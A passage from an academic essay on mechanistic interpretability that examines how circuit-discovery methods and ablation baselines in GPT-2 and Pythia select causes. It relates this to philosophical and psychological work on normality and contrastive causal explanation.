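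Averaging over sizes is a sensible way to compare methods, but a researcher must still publish a circuit of a particular size. High faithfulness also does not guarantee that a method has found the right edges. MIB includes one small model trained to implement a known circuit. In that model, EAP ranked the true edges slightly better with averages as the baseline than with comparison prompts (0.78 against 0.73, where 0.5 is chance), although averages gave worse CMD scores in every test on the other models. One small difference in one artificial model is weak evidence, but it does show that a baseline can do better at identifying the true edges and worse on faithfulness.

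### The case for the rule

One advantage of the rule is that two research groups can compute the same faithfulness score for the same circuit even if they disagree about what makes a good explanation. They need to agree only on a baseline, a measure of the behaviour and a cut-off, not on what is normal, what the explanation is for or what its readers already know.

A claim of sufficiency can also be false. Makou and colleagues cut EAP-IG circuits down to the size of their ACDC circuits. In the four larger models, the reduced EAP-IG circuits got between 2% and 15% of prompts right, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC, so the remaining EAP-IG edges were not sufficient. All 75 ACDC circuits outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size.

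*MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to search for circuits. It treats high faithfulness as insufficient because a search can exploit its own scoring rule. It also checks whether removing the circuit from the full model destroys the behaviour, whether a random circuit of the same size fails, and whether the circuit contains components that researchers had already identified.

### Two smallest sets in the example network

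In the example network, we can check every possible circuit. For each one, we keep the cue X in the input, let the circuit's components compute as usual, and set the others either to zero or to their values on a text without the cue. G is on in that text, and M and B are off.

| Components kept | Y if the others are zero | Y if the others take cue-free values |
|---|---|---|
| none | off | off |
| G | off | off |
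| M | off | on |
| B | off | on |
| G and M | on | on |
| G and B | on | on |
| M and B | off | on |
| G, M and B | on | on |

With zeros as the baseline, {G, M} and {G, B} are equally small and perfectly faithful. With cue-free values as the baseline, the same is true of {M} and {B}. In both cases the rule gives no reason to prefer M to B, although M produced the output and B was off in the run we wanted to explain. The circuits containing B are faithful only because the experiment meant to isolate the explanation removes M, which causes B to fire.

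This is an instance of a more general result in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025). They divide circuits into AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER gate sums its inputs. They prove that the smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of each AND and ADDER gate but only one edge of each OR gate, and it can be any of that gate's edges. So when a model has redundant routes, the rule doesn't determine which one to report.

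A common remedy is to also require completeness, meaning that the behaviour should disappear when we remove the circuit from the full model. With zeros as the baseline, this doesn't help, because removing either {G, M} or {G, B} removes G and therefore Y. With cue-free values as the baseline, neither {M} nor {B} is complete, and the smallest set that is both faithful and complete is {M, B}. Completeness therefore adds the idle component to the explanation. This helps someone who wants to disable the behaviour, but not someone who wants to know what produced it on this text.

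Holding the kept components at their values from the original run, as in a witness, works better here. B then stays off, and only the circuits containing M succeed. But this would not help if B copied X as M does, since both would be on and either would be enough.

### Rival circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for rival circuits for the indirect-object task. They used DiscoGP, a mask-learning method that rewards accuracy, few edges, and failure of the task when those edges are removed. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They set removed edges to zero and counted an answer as correct if the right name was more probable than the wrong one.

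The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both got every prompt right. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in the two circuits combined. Chen, Jin and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On eight other tasks, they also found pairs of circuits with accuracies above 91% and overlaps between 5% and 11%.

Chen, Jin and colleagues then ran the search 20 times on the indirect-object task. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, the runs differed only in their random starting values, and 20 edges appeared in every circuit. They take such a small overlap as evidence against a common core. But the 11 shared edges look quite like a core, even though each circuit also contains hundreds of others. Those 11 are over 90% accurate by themselves,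 and 20 random sets as large as these circuits would almost certainly have no edge in common.

Three of the 11 edges are enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to attention head 10.7, then to the output. Deleting all three from the circuits already found reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, which is about chance. When Chen, Jin and colleagues barred the search from using them, it found no circuit above 80% accuracy.

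No single edge seems indispensable, since removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two, however, reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain, because cutting one link of a chain should already stop whatever flows along the whole chain, so cutting a second should make little difference.

Their other argument depends on splitting the prompts into two halves, one where the right name comes first, as in the prompt about Mary and John, and one where it comes second. For each half, the search found accurate circuits that use none of the three edges. But within each half the right name is always in the same position, so these circuits may be performing an easier task, copying the name in that position without detecting that a name repeats.

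Even so, the division raises a problem with how researchers define a behaviour. If a model handles the two word orders differently, a search over both will return one circuit that mixes two mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid this by grouping examples that the model seems to process similarly and then finding a circuit for each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses and tests them by comparing how faithful the circuits are on different groups.

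### How the settings change the overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues also repeated the search with older methods. They changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer, and only the random starting values for Edge Pruning, the mask-learning method of Bhaskar and colleagues. The table shows their results for the indirect-object task.

| Method | Setting | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Average accuracy |
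|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Baseline from comparison prompts | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| ACDC | Baseline of zero | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning | Match all next-token probabilities | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |
| Edge Pruning | Get the task right | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |

When ACDC replaced activations with those from comparison prompts, 29% of the edges it ever selected appeared in every run. When it used zeros instead, only 4% did, and the circuits were about six times as large. One likely reason is that activations from a comparison prompt preserve whatever it shares with the original prompt, such as grammar, while zeros remove that information, so the circuit has to include the edges that compute it.

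The choice of loss function made a similar difference. Thousands of different edge sets may do the task by ranking "Mary" above "John", but far fewer will also match GPT-2's probability for every possible next token. Some of the disagreement between circuits therefore comes from using a loss that only requires them to do the task.

EAP is deterministic, but its circuits changed when Chen, Jin and colleagues changed the names in the prompts, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob. The more edges they kept, the less the circuits overlapped. It is hard to see why the mechanism for finding an indirect object should depend on those names, so at least some of the variation probably comes from the method.

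They also give a theoretical reason to expect rival circuits. If each edge adds roughly a fixed amount to the output, a circuit's answer depends only on the sum of its edges' contributions. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that many different ones must have almost the same sum, and small differences in the sum don't change the answer as long as the right answer wins by a clear margin. This explains why a search can find many sufficient sets, but it doesn't imply that the model contains as many mechanisms.

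### Different circuits for the same copying task

Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in what the model does. In their copying task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the same five words again, and it should continue with the target. They varied only how common the words were in the Pythia models' training data. They used four frequency bands and one mixture, with three sets of prompts for each, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

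In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency. Circuits from different frequency bands shared only 37% of their edges on average, but two circuits from the same band shared only 39%. The low overlap between bands is therefore not good evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently.

Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared under all five conditions and added those that appeared under only one. The improvement on other bands was 81% as large as on the added edges' own band in the smallest model and 97% as large in the largest, whereas edges specialised for rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words. The edges' small advantage on their own band almost disappeared with zeros as the baseline, but zeros also damaged the larger models' circuits so badly that little was left to measure.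 With averages as the baseline, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, but it was larger than before in the three largest, so this test is weaker evidence against specialisation.

The circuits share a core that is larger than their strict intersection. The edges found under all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. In the four larger models, the edges found under at least three conditions closed 99% or more of the remaining gap. Requiring an edge to appear in every run can therefore exclude edges the model relies on, because a search may replace any of them with a substitute in one run. This is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the 11 edges common to 20 runs in GPT-2.

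To check whether the tests could have missed a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, direct ablation confirmed that copying relied on the attention heads and recall on the MLPs. The same procedure distinguished the two mechanisms. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21%, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

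A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found circuits that differed in structure but transferred well between bands. Both experiments used only Pythia models and mainly ACDC, which keeps or removes an edge at all text positions at once, so they could have missed differences at particular positions.

### Exhaustive search in small networks

These studies used imperfect searches, but even a nearly exhaustive search can find many circuits that reproduce the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check almost everything. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that were consistent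 with their activations.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These totals overstate the difficulty of applying the smallest-set rule, because they include every perfect circuit above a minimum level of sparsity, not just the smallest ones. However, Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments either. They also question whether it should, since a difference of one node is a poor reason to reject a completely different account of how a network works. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network might not need a unique explanation. But two of these explanations can disagree about which algorithm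 the network runs, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

### Many mechanisms or many descriptions of one

Rival circuits could mean that the model has several mechanisms for the same behaviour, or that one mechanism has several adequate descriptions. Chen, Jin and colleagues prefer the first reading. They distinguish their circuits from backup heads and say that the rival circuits are all active in normal operation.

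The paper's own results make it doubtful that the two indirect-object circuits are independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, along with thousands of others, but accuracy falls to 46%. If the second circuit were already working independently, accuracy should have fallen less. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal destroys the behaviour, so it was unlikely to find two that could each work without the other.

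Makou and colleagues favour the second reading for their copying task, but more cautiously. They distinguish three possible sources of variation: an unstable search, several minimal descriptions of the same computation, and several independent pathways in the model. They think their results directly support the first two but are only compatible with the third, which would have to be tested by disabling several circuits in turn.

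That caution is justified, because successful transfer does not show that two circuits describe the same mechanism. In the example network, {M} and {B} are different routes and only one was in use, but both would pass any transfer test because each produces Y on every text that has the cue and has G on. The experiment with two rules does not test this case, because its routes computed different answers. It shows that the procedure can distinguish copying from recall, but not that it could distinguish two ways of copying.

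Shared components are also poor evidence of a shared mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks. In Gemma-2 models, EAP-IG selected mostly the same components for any two tasks, and exactly the same ones for Boolean logic and indirect objects. When the circuits consisted of individual neurons, tasks never overlapped by more than 12%.

### Whether an optimised mask describes the intact model

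The three-edge circuit in GPT-2 gives a reason for doubt. It gets 86.7% of prompts right, even though its only attention head, 10.7, is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found pushing the intact model towards the wrong name. The circuit probably succeeds because it sets to zero all the inputs that determine where the head attends. The head would then attend equally to every word and lower each name's score in proportion to how often the name appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would score higher. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers that name's score, so if this explanation is right, the circuit solves the task by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

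Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem more systematically in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* and called it context distortion. When researchers replace everything outside a circuit, the components inside receive unusual inputs and may not compute what they normally do. A circuit can then score well because it happens to suit the replacement values.

To separate this from any weakness in the search, they made many circuits of equal size by swapping some components of published circuits for others. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, with removed edges set to values from other prompts. For one task, comparing years, they instead measured how often the circuit's answer was correct. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score did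 worse on this second measure.

When both measurements used values from other prompts as the baseline, 4% to 8% of circuit pairs were misranked on four tasks in pretrained models. When faithfulness was measured with zeros as the baseline instead, the share of misranked pairs on the year-comparison task rose from 4% to 53%. In those misranked pairs, the preferred circuit answered correctly 26 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit. Circuits found by four automated methods were misranked in 13% to 24% of pairs, even when zeros were not used as the baseline.

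Some misranking is expected because the two measures differ. The size of a change in probabilities doesn't determine whether the answer flips, and a small change can be enough if the answer was close. But when Geng and colleagues restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 persistent cases, the ranking reversed in 96 of them. This is good evidence that the artificial context partly caused the misranking, at least in the cases they selected. Their check on new prompts has a similar limitation, because it runs each circuit with the rest of the model replaced. It can show that one circuit reproduces the model's answers better than another, but not that the intact model uses either.

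An optimised mask is therefore best treated as evidence of what a set of components can do under a particular baseline. Saying what they did in the original run also requires evidence from that run. In the example network, requiring every member of the smallest set to be an actual cause of the output would exclude B, leaving {G, M} with zeros as the baseline or {M} with cue-free values. Whether G belongs in the explanation would still depend on the baseline, which amounts to an assumption about what the component would normally do.

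## Selecting the abnormal cause

A researcher who switches a component off, or swaps in its average value, assumes something about what the component would otherwise have done. This kind of assumption is explicit in one long-standing view of causal selection, which holds that people cite the cause that departs from what usually happens or what ought to happen, and leave the normal conditions in the background.

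The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the view in *Causation in the Law* (1959), where they tried to explain how courts pick out the cause of an accident from its many conditions. Oxygen is a mere condition of a house fire because houses always contain it. But in a factory that keeps oxygen away from part of its process, an oxygen leak could well be the cause of a fire. Oxygen plays the same chemical role in both fires, but its presence is abnormal only in that part of the factory.

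This view seems to give the answer most readers would want in the example network. G is on in 95% of text and M in only 10%, so M is the abnormal cause of Y and G is a background condition. But whether the view gives this answer depends on how we measure normality, and over which texts.

### Frequencies and rules

"Normal" can mean either common or permitted. The standard example of the difference is a story about pens, which Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) discuss in *Cause and Norm*. A philosophy department lets its administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but expects faculty to buy their own. In practice, both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, leaving the receptionist without one to write down an important message. Either of them could have prevented the problem by leaving a pen. Even so, participants tended to agree that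 the professor caused it (5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) and to disagree that the assistant did (2.8).

The professor broke a rule but did nothing unusual, since faculty often took pens. Hitchcock and Knobe think frequencies and rules influence people in the same way, by affecting which alternatives seem relevant. People more naturally imagine the professor obeying the rule, which would have prevented the problem, than the assistant giving up a pen that assistants may take. Hitchcock and Knobe found the same pattern with a machine that short-circuits if two wires touch the battery at the same time, when the design allowed only one of the wires to touch it.

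The two kinds of norm can conflict. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a version of the story in which assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, while faculty are forbidden to take them but always do. Participants still tended to name the faculty member, so the rule mattered more than how often each group took pens. Icard and colleagues treat normality as a single quantity that combines both kinds of norm, but leave open how people combine them.

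### Ranking possible worlds

Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock formalized the view in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). On the Halpern-Pearl definition, a component is a cause if changing it removes the outcome, possibly with some other components held at their actual values. Each such test describes a possible world, and Halpern and Hitchcock rank these worlds by how normal they are. A test counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one, and the best cause is the one whose test gives the most normal world.

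Suppose we rank worlds in the example network by how many components are in an unusual state. The actual run has one, because M is on. If we switch M off and hold B off, the resulting world has none, so this test counts and M is a cause. If we switch G off instead, the resulting world has two, because M is still on. That world is less normal than the actual one, so this test doesn't count and G is not a cause at all.

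But we could also rank worlds by how often the whole combination of states occurs. The actual combination occurs in 9.5% of text. With the cue present, the combination with G off occurs in 0.5%, and the one with both M and B off never occurs, because B fires whenever M fails to. Neither is as common as the actual combination, so neither M nor G would be a cause. This strange result comes only from reading "normal" differently.

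According to *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015), the ranking rests on our "possibly subjective" judgments about what is normal in a context. Some judgment is hard to avoid when only an experimenter could produce many of the worlds to be ranked. *Following the FAD* also presents evidence that the theory doesn't match what people say about several variations on a simple scenario.

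### Joint and alternative causes

In the pen story, the outcome needed both causes. Icard and colleagues tested what happens when either cause alone is enough. They recruited 480 people for each of two experiments and analysed responses from 426 and 370 after excluding those who misunderstood the story.

In one story, Suzy and Billy enter a room and a motion detector goes off. For some participants the detector needs two people in the room (joint causes), and for others one is enough (alternative causes). Suzy always has permission to be there, but in some versions Billy doesn't. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. The first experiment used four stories like this one, about broken rules. The second used four stories about unlikely events, such as an improbable roll of the dice.

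| Kind of norm | Structure | Rating when the cause was abnormal | Rating when it was normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Joint | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rule | Alternative | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequency | Joint | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequency | Alternative | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Participants gave the abnormal cause a higher rating if the outcome needed both causes, and a lower rating if either was enough. Icard and colleagues call these effects abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation. Deflation is more surprising, because if participants were simply expressing blame, Billy's rating should go up when he breaks the rule, however the detector works. Blame may still have had some influence, because inflation was weaker in the one story with a good outcome, where people may have been reluctant to give a rule-breaker credit.

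In earlier experiments, Kominsky and colleagues (2015) found that how normal one cause is also affects how people rate the other. In one, Alex wins a game by getting heads on a coin and a high enough total on two dice. Participants were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when the dice roll was unlikely to succeed. This effect disappeared when either the coin or the dice alone would have been enough to win.

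### A measure of causal strength

Icard and colleagues propose a measure that gives all of these patterns. For a cause C that was present, they define its strength as

K(C) = P(C = 0) × necessity + P(C = 1) × sufficiency

Necessity is the probability that the outcome disappears if we remove C from the actual situation. Sufficiency is the probability that the outcome occurs if we put C in place and let the other conditions vary as they normally do. P(C = 1) is the probability that a person imagines C as present. Icard and colleagues assume that this probability is higher when C is more normal, so if only frequencies matter, we can use the frequency of C as P(C = 1).

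The formula comes from a simple account of how people might judge causes. Someone imagines the situation many times, sometimes with C and sometimes without. They check whether the outcome disappears when C is absent, and whether C is enough to produce the outcome when it is present. K is the proportion of these checks that succeed.

Suppose first that the outcome needs both C and another cause, A, and both were present. Removing C always removes the outcome, so necessity is 1. Adding C produces the outcome only if A is also there, so sufficiency is P(A). Writing P(C) for P(C = 1), this gives

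K(C) = (1 − P(C)) + P(C)P(A) = 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A))

Unless A is certain to be present, K falls as C becomes more common. This effect is called abnormal inflation. K also rises with P(A), so an unlikely dice roll lowers the coin's score. Woodward gives the same formula in a manuscript but at one point mistakenly says that K increases as C becomes more common. Icard and colleagues derive a decrease, which Woodward's own conclusion that people select the rarer cause also requires.

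Now suppose either cause is enough to produce the outcome. Removing C changes nothing while A is present, so necessity is 0. C guarantees the outcome, so sufficiency is 1. Then K(C) = P(C). C therefore scores higher when it is more common, which is abnormal deflation, and the frequency of A makes no difference.

Deflation could matter a lot for redundant components. Suppose B in the example network were a general copying component instead of a backup, and were on in 30% of text, including every text with the cue. M and B would then be alternative causes of Y, each producing it only if G was on. K would be 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 for M and 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 for B. So although this rule is about abnormal causes, K would be higher for the less specialised of the two redundant components. Many interpretability researchers would probably choose the more specialised one.

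### Cases where the measure fails

Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, looked for the same patterns in animations of moving balls, with no people or rules involved. As Woodward describes the design, balls A and B roll towards a stationary ball E, and blockers sometimes stop them on the way. In the joint version, E goes through a gate only if both balls hit it, and in the alternative version one is enough. Participants watched how often each ball reached E, then chose which of two "because" sentences better described what happened. When both balls reached E, the choices showed inflation in the joint version and deflation in the alternative version, as K predicts.

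K made the wrong prediction when both balls were blocked in the joint version. Either block was enough to keep E from going through the gate, and in such cases K gives a higher score to the block that happens more often. But participants chose each block half of the time.

This case is relevant to explaining why a model failed to do something. If the cue is missing from a text and G happens to be off, either is enough to prevent Y. With B pinned off, K is 0.90 for M being off and 0.05 for G being off. If people judge this case as they judged the blocked balls, they would not favor M so strongly over G.

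Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, used games of chance to find further problems. In one game, a player draws a ball from each of three urns and needs at least two coloured balls to win. The urns hold 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls out of 20. The player draws three coloured balls, so no single draw is necessary for the win. Calculated from the simple frequencies, K is about 0.05 for the first urn, 0.48 for the second and 0.50 for the third. The 191 participants in the main analysis rated the second urn highest, at 6.52 out of 9. They rated the third urn, which has the highest K, lowest at 5.12, though this was not significantly below the first urn's 5.52.

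Woodward thinks K can accommodate this result if we apply it in two steps. The player can win with any of three pairs of urns. We first choose the most probable pair, the second and third urns, and then the rarer draw within it, which is the one from the middle urn. This is a reasonable way to extend the measure, but it adds a step that the formula doesn't contain, and someone has to decide how to divide the causes into pairs.

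Quillien and Lucas instead suggest that people imagine alternatives that are both likely and similar to what actually happened, and then judge how strongly the cause and the outcome are correlated across them. In their model, each event keeps its actual value with probability s and otherwise is redrawn according to its usual frequency. A value of s = 0.73 fit their data best.

To test whether what actually happened affects the ratings, they repeated the game but had the player draw a black ball from the third urn. The player now needed both of the other draws. Participants rated the rarest urn at 7.65 and the middle urn at 6.36, reversing their order from the first version. The correlation measure predicts this reversal. Across the two versions, its correlation with the average ratings was 0.99, compared with 0.67 for K, but there were only five averages to fit. In another game with two colours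 of ball, K fitted better (0.98 against 0.80).

Their smallest study may be the most relevant to neural networks. The player drew from four urns and needed only three coloured balls to win, so each draw contributed but none was necessary. K is about 0.08 for each rare draw and 0.15 for each common one, but the 37 participants rated the rare draws higher (6.45 against 5.35). Networks probably contain many groups of components that are partially redundant in this way. In such cases, K and the correlation measure can lead to opposite choices, even though both are meant to describe how normality affects selection.

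Droop, Quillien and Bramley (2025), in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, tested 284 people on still more complicated structures, where participants had to infer whether some of the causes had occurred. When all the observed events had happened, participants again tended to favour the rarer of the observed causes. But in 61% of all responses, they cited an inferred cause instead of an observed one, more often than the model predicted. Normality was therefore only one influence on which causes they reported.

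### The example network under two distributions

In the original run, with B pinned off, Y needs both M and G, so they are joint causes. Their frequencies over all text give

K(M) = 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.995

K(G) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

This agrees with the intuitive answer. But if we don't pin B, switching M off no longer removes Y, so M's necessity falls to 0 and its score to 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. G then has the higher score. A normality rule therefore doesn't solve the problem of backups, which we have to deal with before applying the rule.

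Interpretability researchers rarely measure frequencies over all text. They usually build a dataset for one task, in which nearly every prompt contains the cue. Suppose the cue is present in 99% of prompts and G is still on in 95%.

| Reference distribution | M with B pinned | M with B free | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text | 0.995 | 0.095 | 0.145 |
| Task dataset | 0.951 | 0.941 | 0.991 |

Now G scores higher than M even with B pinned. The network and the run we are explaining are the same, but on the task dataset M is almost always on, and the unusual prompts are the ones where G is off.

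For two joint causes, the ranking depends entirely on these frequencies. Subtracting one score from the other gives

K(M) − K(G) = P(G) − P(M)

so M ranks higher exactly when the cue occurs in less than 95% of the texts we count. The interventions establish that M and G are joint causes, but after that they have no influence on which comes first.

The reversal occurs with Quillien and Lucas's correlation measure as well as with K. With B pinned and s = 0.73, M scores 0.97 and G scores 0.20 over all text, but M scores 0.41 and G scores 0.91 on the task dataset.

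Published circuits raise the same issue in a more extreme form. Every prompt in Wang and colleagues' indirect-object dataset repeats a name, so a repeated name there is as normal as oxygen in a house. Woodward cites an experiment by Cheng and Novick in which participants did not call a factor a cause if it was always present. A normality rule applied strictly to this dataset would put the heads that detect the repetition in the background, although they are among the most interesting parts of the circuit. To single them out, we have to include other sentences when deciding what is normal. These could come from the training data, from users' prompts, or from a set written for comparison. The choice may change which causes the rule selects, and who should make it is a separate problem.

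### What ablation baselines assume about normal states

Most circuit papers don't mention normality, but their choice of ablation baseline implies what is normal for a component. Under zero ablation, the normal value is zero. Under mean ablation, it is the component's average over some set of inputs. Under resample ablation, which uses the component's value on another input, it is whatever value the component takes on those other inputs.

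We can compare the three in the example network with B pinned off. When averaging gives M or G a value between 0 and 1, we set Y to the product of M and G. The table shows the loss in Y from replacing one component. For resampling, the loss is averaged over many draws.

| Baseline | M, all text | G, all text | M, task dataset | G, task dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
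| Resample | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Zero ablation gives M and G the same score on both distributions. This is reasonable for M, which is usually off. But G is nearly always on, so its score of 1 shows what would happen in the rare case where G is off.

Mean and resample ablation rank M above G over all text and below it on the task dataset, just as K does. In this network, the loss from ablating a component with either baseline is one minus the component's frequency, so the difference between M's and G's losses equals the difference between their K scores. A researcher who uses either baseline here is therefore selecting the abnormal component, and which component is abnormal depends on the inputs used to compute the baseline.

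The choice of inputs mattered in the same way for Wang and colleagues, who took their averages from sentences with three different names. If they had used the task prompts, which repeat a name, the normal state of a head that detects repetition would have been to signal a repetition, and the head would have seemed less important than it is.

An average may also be a value that a component never takes. M is always either on or off, so no text puts it at 0.10. If the average state of a real component is equally unnatural, it is odd to call it normal, and later components may respond to it in ways they otherwise never would. Resampling avoids this problem for a single component. But if the researcher draws each component's value from a different text, the combination may still be one that no text produces. Taking all the values from one text keeps them consistent with each other, though the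 values inside the circuit still come from a different run. Such combinations probably cause part of the context distortion that Geng and colleagues found.

The best baseline may also depend on the type of component. Most transcoder features are inactive on most text, so zero is close to their usual state. Attention heads and MLPs almost always output something, so zero is usually a poor description of their normal state. Describing them as "on" or "off" can also be misleading. GPT-2's first MLP is active on every token, which makes it look like G, but its exact output varies from token to token and any particular output may be rare. It counts as a normal background condition only if a researcher chooses to describe its state coarsely, for example as "processing the current token".

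### Whether everyday selection applies to networks

Most of these experiments asked about single events, such as one win in a game, whereas a circuit usually explains a type of behaviour across many prompts. Woodward leaves open whether people select causes in the same way when they make general claims, and argues that some general claims shouldn't depend on frequencies at all. For example, the claim that a poison is very likely to kill anyone who takes it remains true whether people take it often or almost never. Such claims are useful partly because they also hold in places where the cause is more or less common. Similarly, a claim about how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects shouldn't become false because people start writing more sentences that contain them.

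This is a good reason to keep frequencies out of claims about what a component does, but a weaker reason to ignore them when choosing which components to mention, because changing the order of M and G doesn't change any result in the table of interventions. The objection also applies less to attribution graphs, which explain one output on one prompt and so resemble the experiments more closely. The normality rule can still be useful for a circuit that covers a whole task, but only if the frequencies come from a broader set of texts than the task.

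Another objection is that components cannot break social rules, and many of the best-known results involve broken rules. In Icard and colleagues' experiments, the effect on joint causes was about twice as large for rules as for frequencies, though the stories were different. *Two types of typicality* starts from the view that ordinary causal judgments are closely related to judgments of responsibility. It uses this view, without defending it directly, to predict how frequencies should affect judgments about the pen story. Its experiments separate what is typical for an agent from other kinds of typicality, and the results fit these predictions and conflict with the standard account. If people select abnormal causes mainly because they are assigning responsibility, we have little reason to expect the same pattern to be useful for attention heads.

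The results with colliding balls are the best reply, because nobody holds a ball responsible for anything. The short-circuiting machine also helps, since a wire can be out of place without having done anything wrong. *Causation and norms of proper functioning* found that judgments about inanimate objects depend strongly on whether the object has malfunctioned. So norms could also apply to a component of a trained network. Two obvious sources for them are how often the component was in a given state on the training data and the function it learned because performing that function reduced the training loss.

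Training frequencies are easier to measure, given access to the training data, than functions, which researchers usually infer from the same kind of experiment that the norm is supposed to help interpret. The two norms can also conflict. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 pushes towards the wrong name on the indirect-object task. If it does this on most such prompts, its behaviour there is statistically normal but abnormal by the standard of helping with the task. It might also have learned some other function, such as preventing the model from becoming overconfident, and so could be working properly. People tend to give rules priority over frequencies, but that doesn't help much in choosing a norm for a head whose function we don't know.

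The most basic objection is that none of this shows how anyone *should* select causes. Icard and colleagues say they based K on how people might think, not on a view about what causal strength really is. Woodward argues that people's choices often serve a sensible goal, such as finding the best place to intervene, but that people sometimes make choices that don't serve their goals. The fact that K fits the ratings well is therefore not enough to justify using it on a network.

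What explanations communicate could partly justify selecting abnormal causes. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg argue in *Learning from explanations* that citing a cause can tell the listener how normal it is, as well as that it occurred. If so, a reader who sees a head named in a circuit may assume that its activity is special to that behaviour. This would be partly wrong for GPT-2's name movers, since most of them also help to continue repeated sequences of random tokens. Researchers could avoid the misunderstanding by selecting components that are unusual, or by reporting how often each component does the same thing elsewhere.

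Preferring the abnormal component also has a justification that doesn't depend on psychology. Over all text, Y occurs 9.5% of the time. Learning that M is on raises this to 95%, while learning that G is on raises it only to 10%, so someone who wants to predict Y has good reason to care more about M. On the task dataset, Y occurs on 94% of prompts. Learning that M is on raises this to 95%, while learning that G is on raises it to 99%, so the same reasoning favours G there.

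## Selecting what differs from a comparison case

The normality rule compares a run with what usually happens, so its result depends on which texts we use to decide what is usual. We could instead compare the run with one particular case and report only the causes that differ between the two. On this view, an explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" Philosophers call what we want to explain the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

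### Fact and foil

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats every explanation as an answer to a why-question. He identifies the question with three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

The topic P is the proposition we want explained, the contrast class X contains P and its alternatives, and the relevance relation R determines what sort of fact can count as an answer. "Because A" is a true answer if P is true, every other member of X is false, A is true, and A bears R to P and X. Suppose we ask why Adam ate the apple. If the alternative was eating a pear, the answer may be that Eve offered him an apple, but if the alternative was refusing the fruit, we need to know his motives.

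Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation R, so almost anything could explain anything. The objection has less force for circuits, because patching fixes R by counting a component as relevant only if replacing its value changes the output. The researcher still has to choose the contrast class X.

Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, asks which causes answer a contrastive question. When there is a famine in India, a farmer may blame the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization may blame the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why there was one in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought.

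Lipton proposes that a good answer to "why P rather than Q?" names a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to not-Q. He elsewhere calls this the Difference Condition. For example, Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he, rather than Jones, developed paresis (a form of brain damage that syphilis can cause), but only if Jones didn't have syphilis too. The idea resembles Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in all but one respect. Lipton points out that choosing Jones as the foil holds fixed everything the two men have in common, even if we don't know everything they share.

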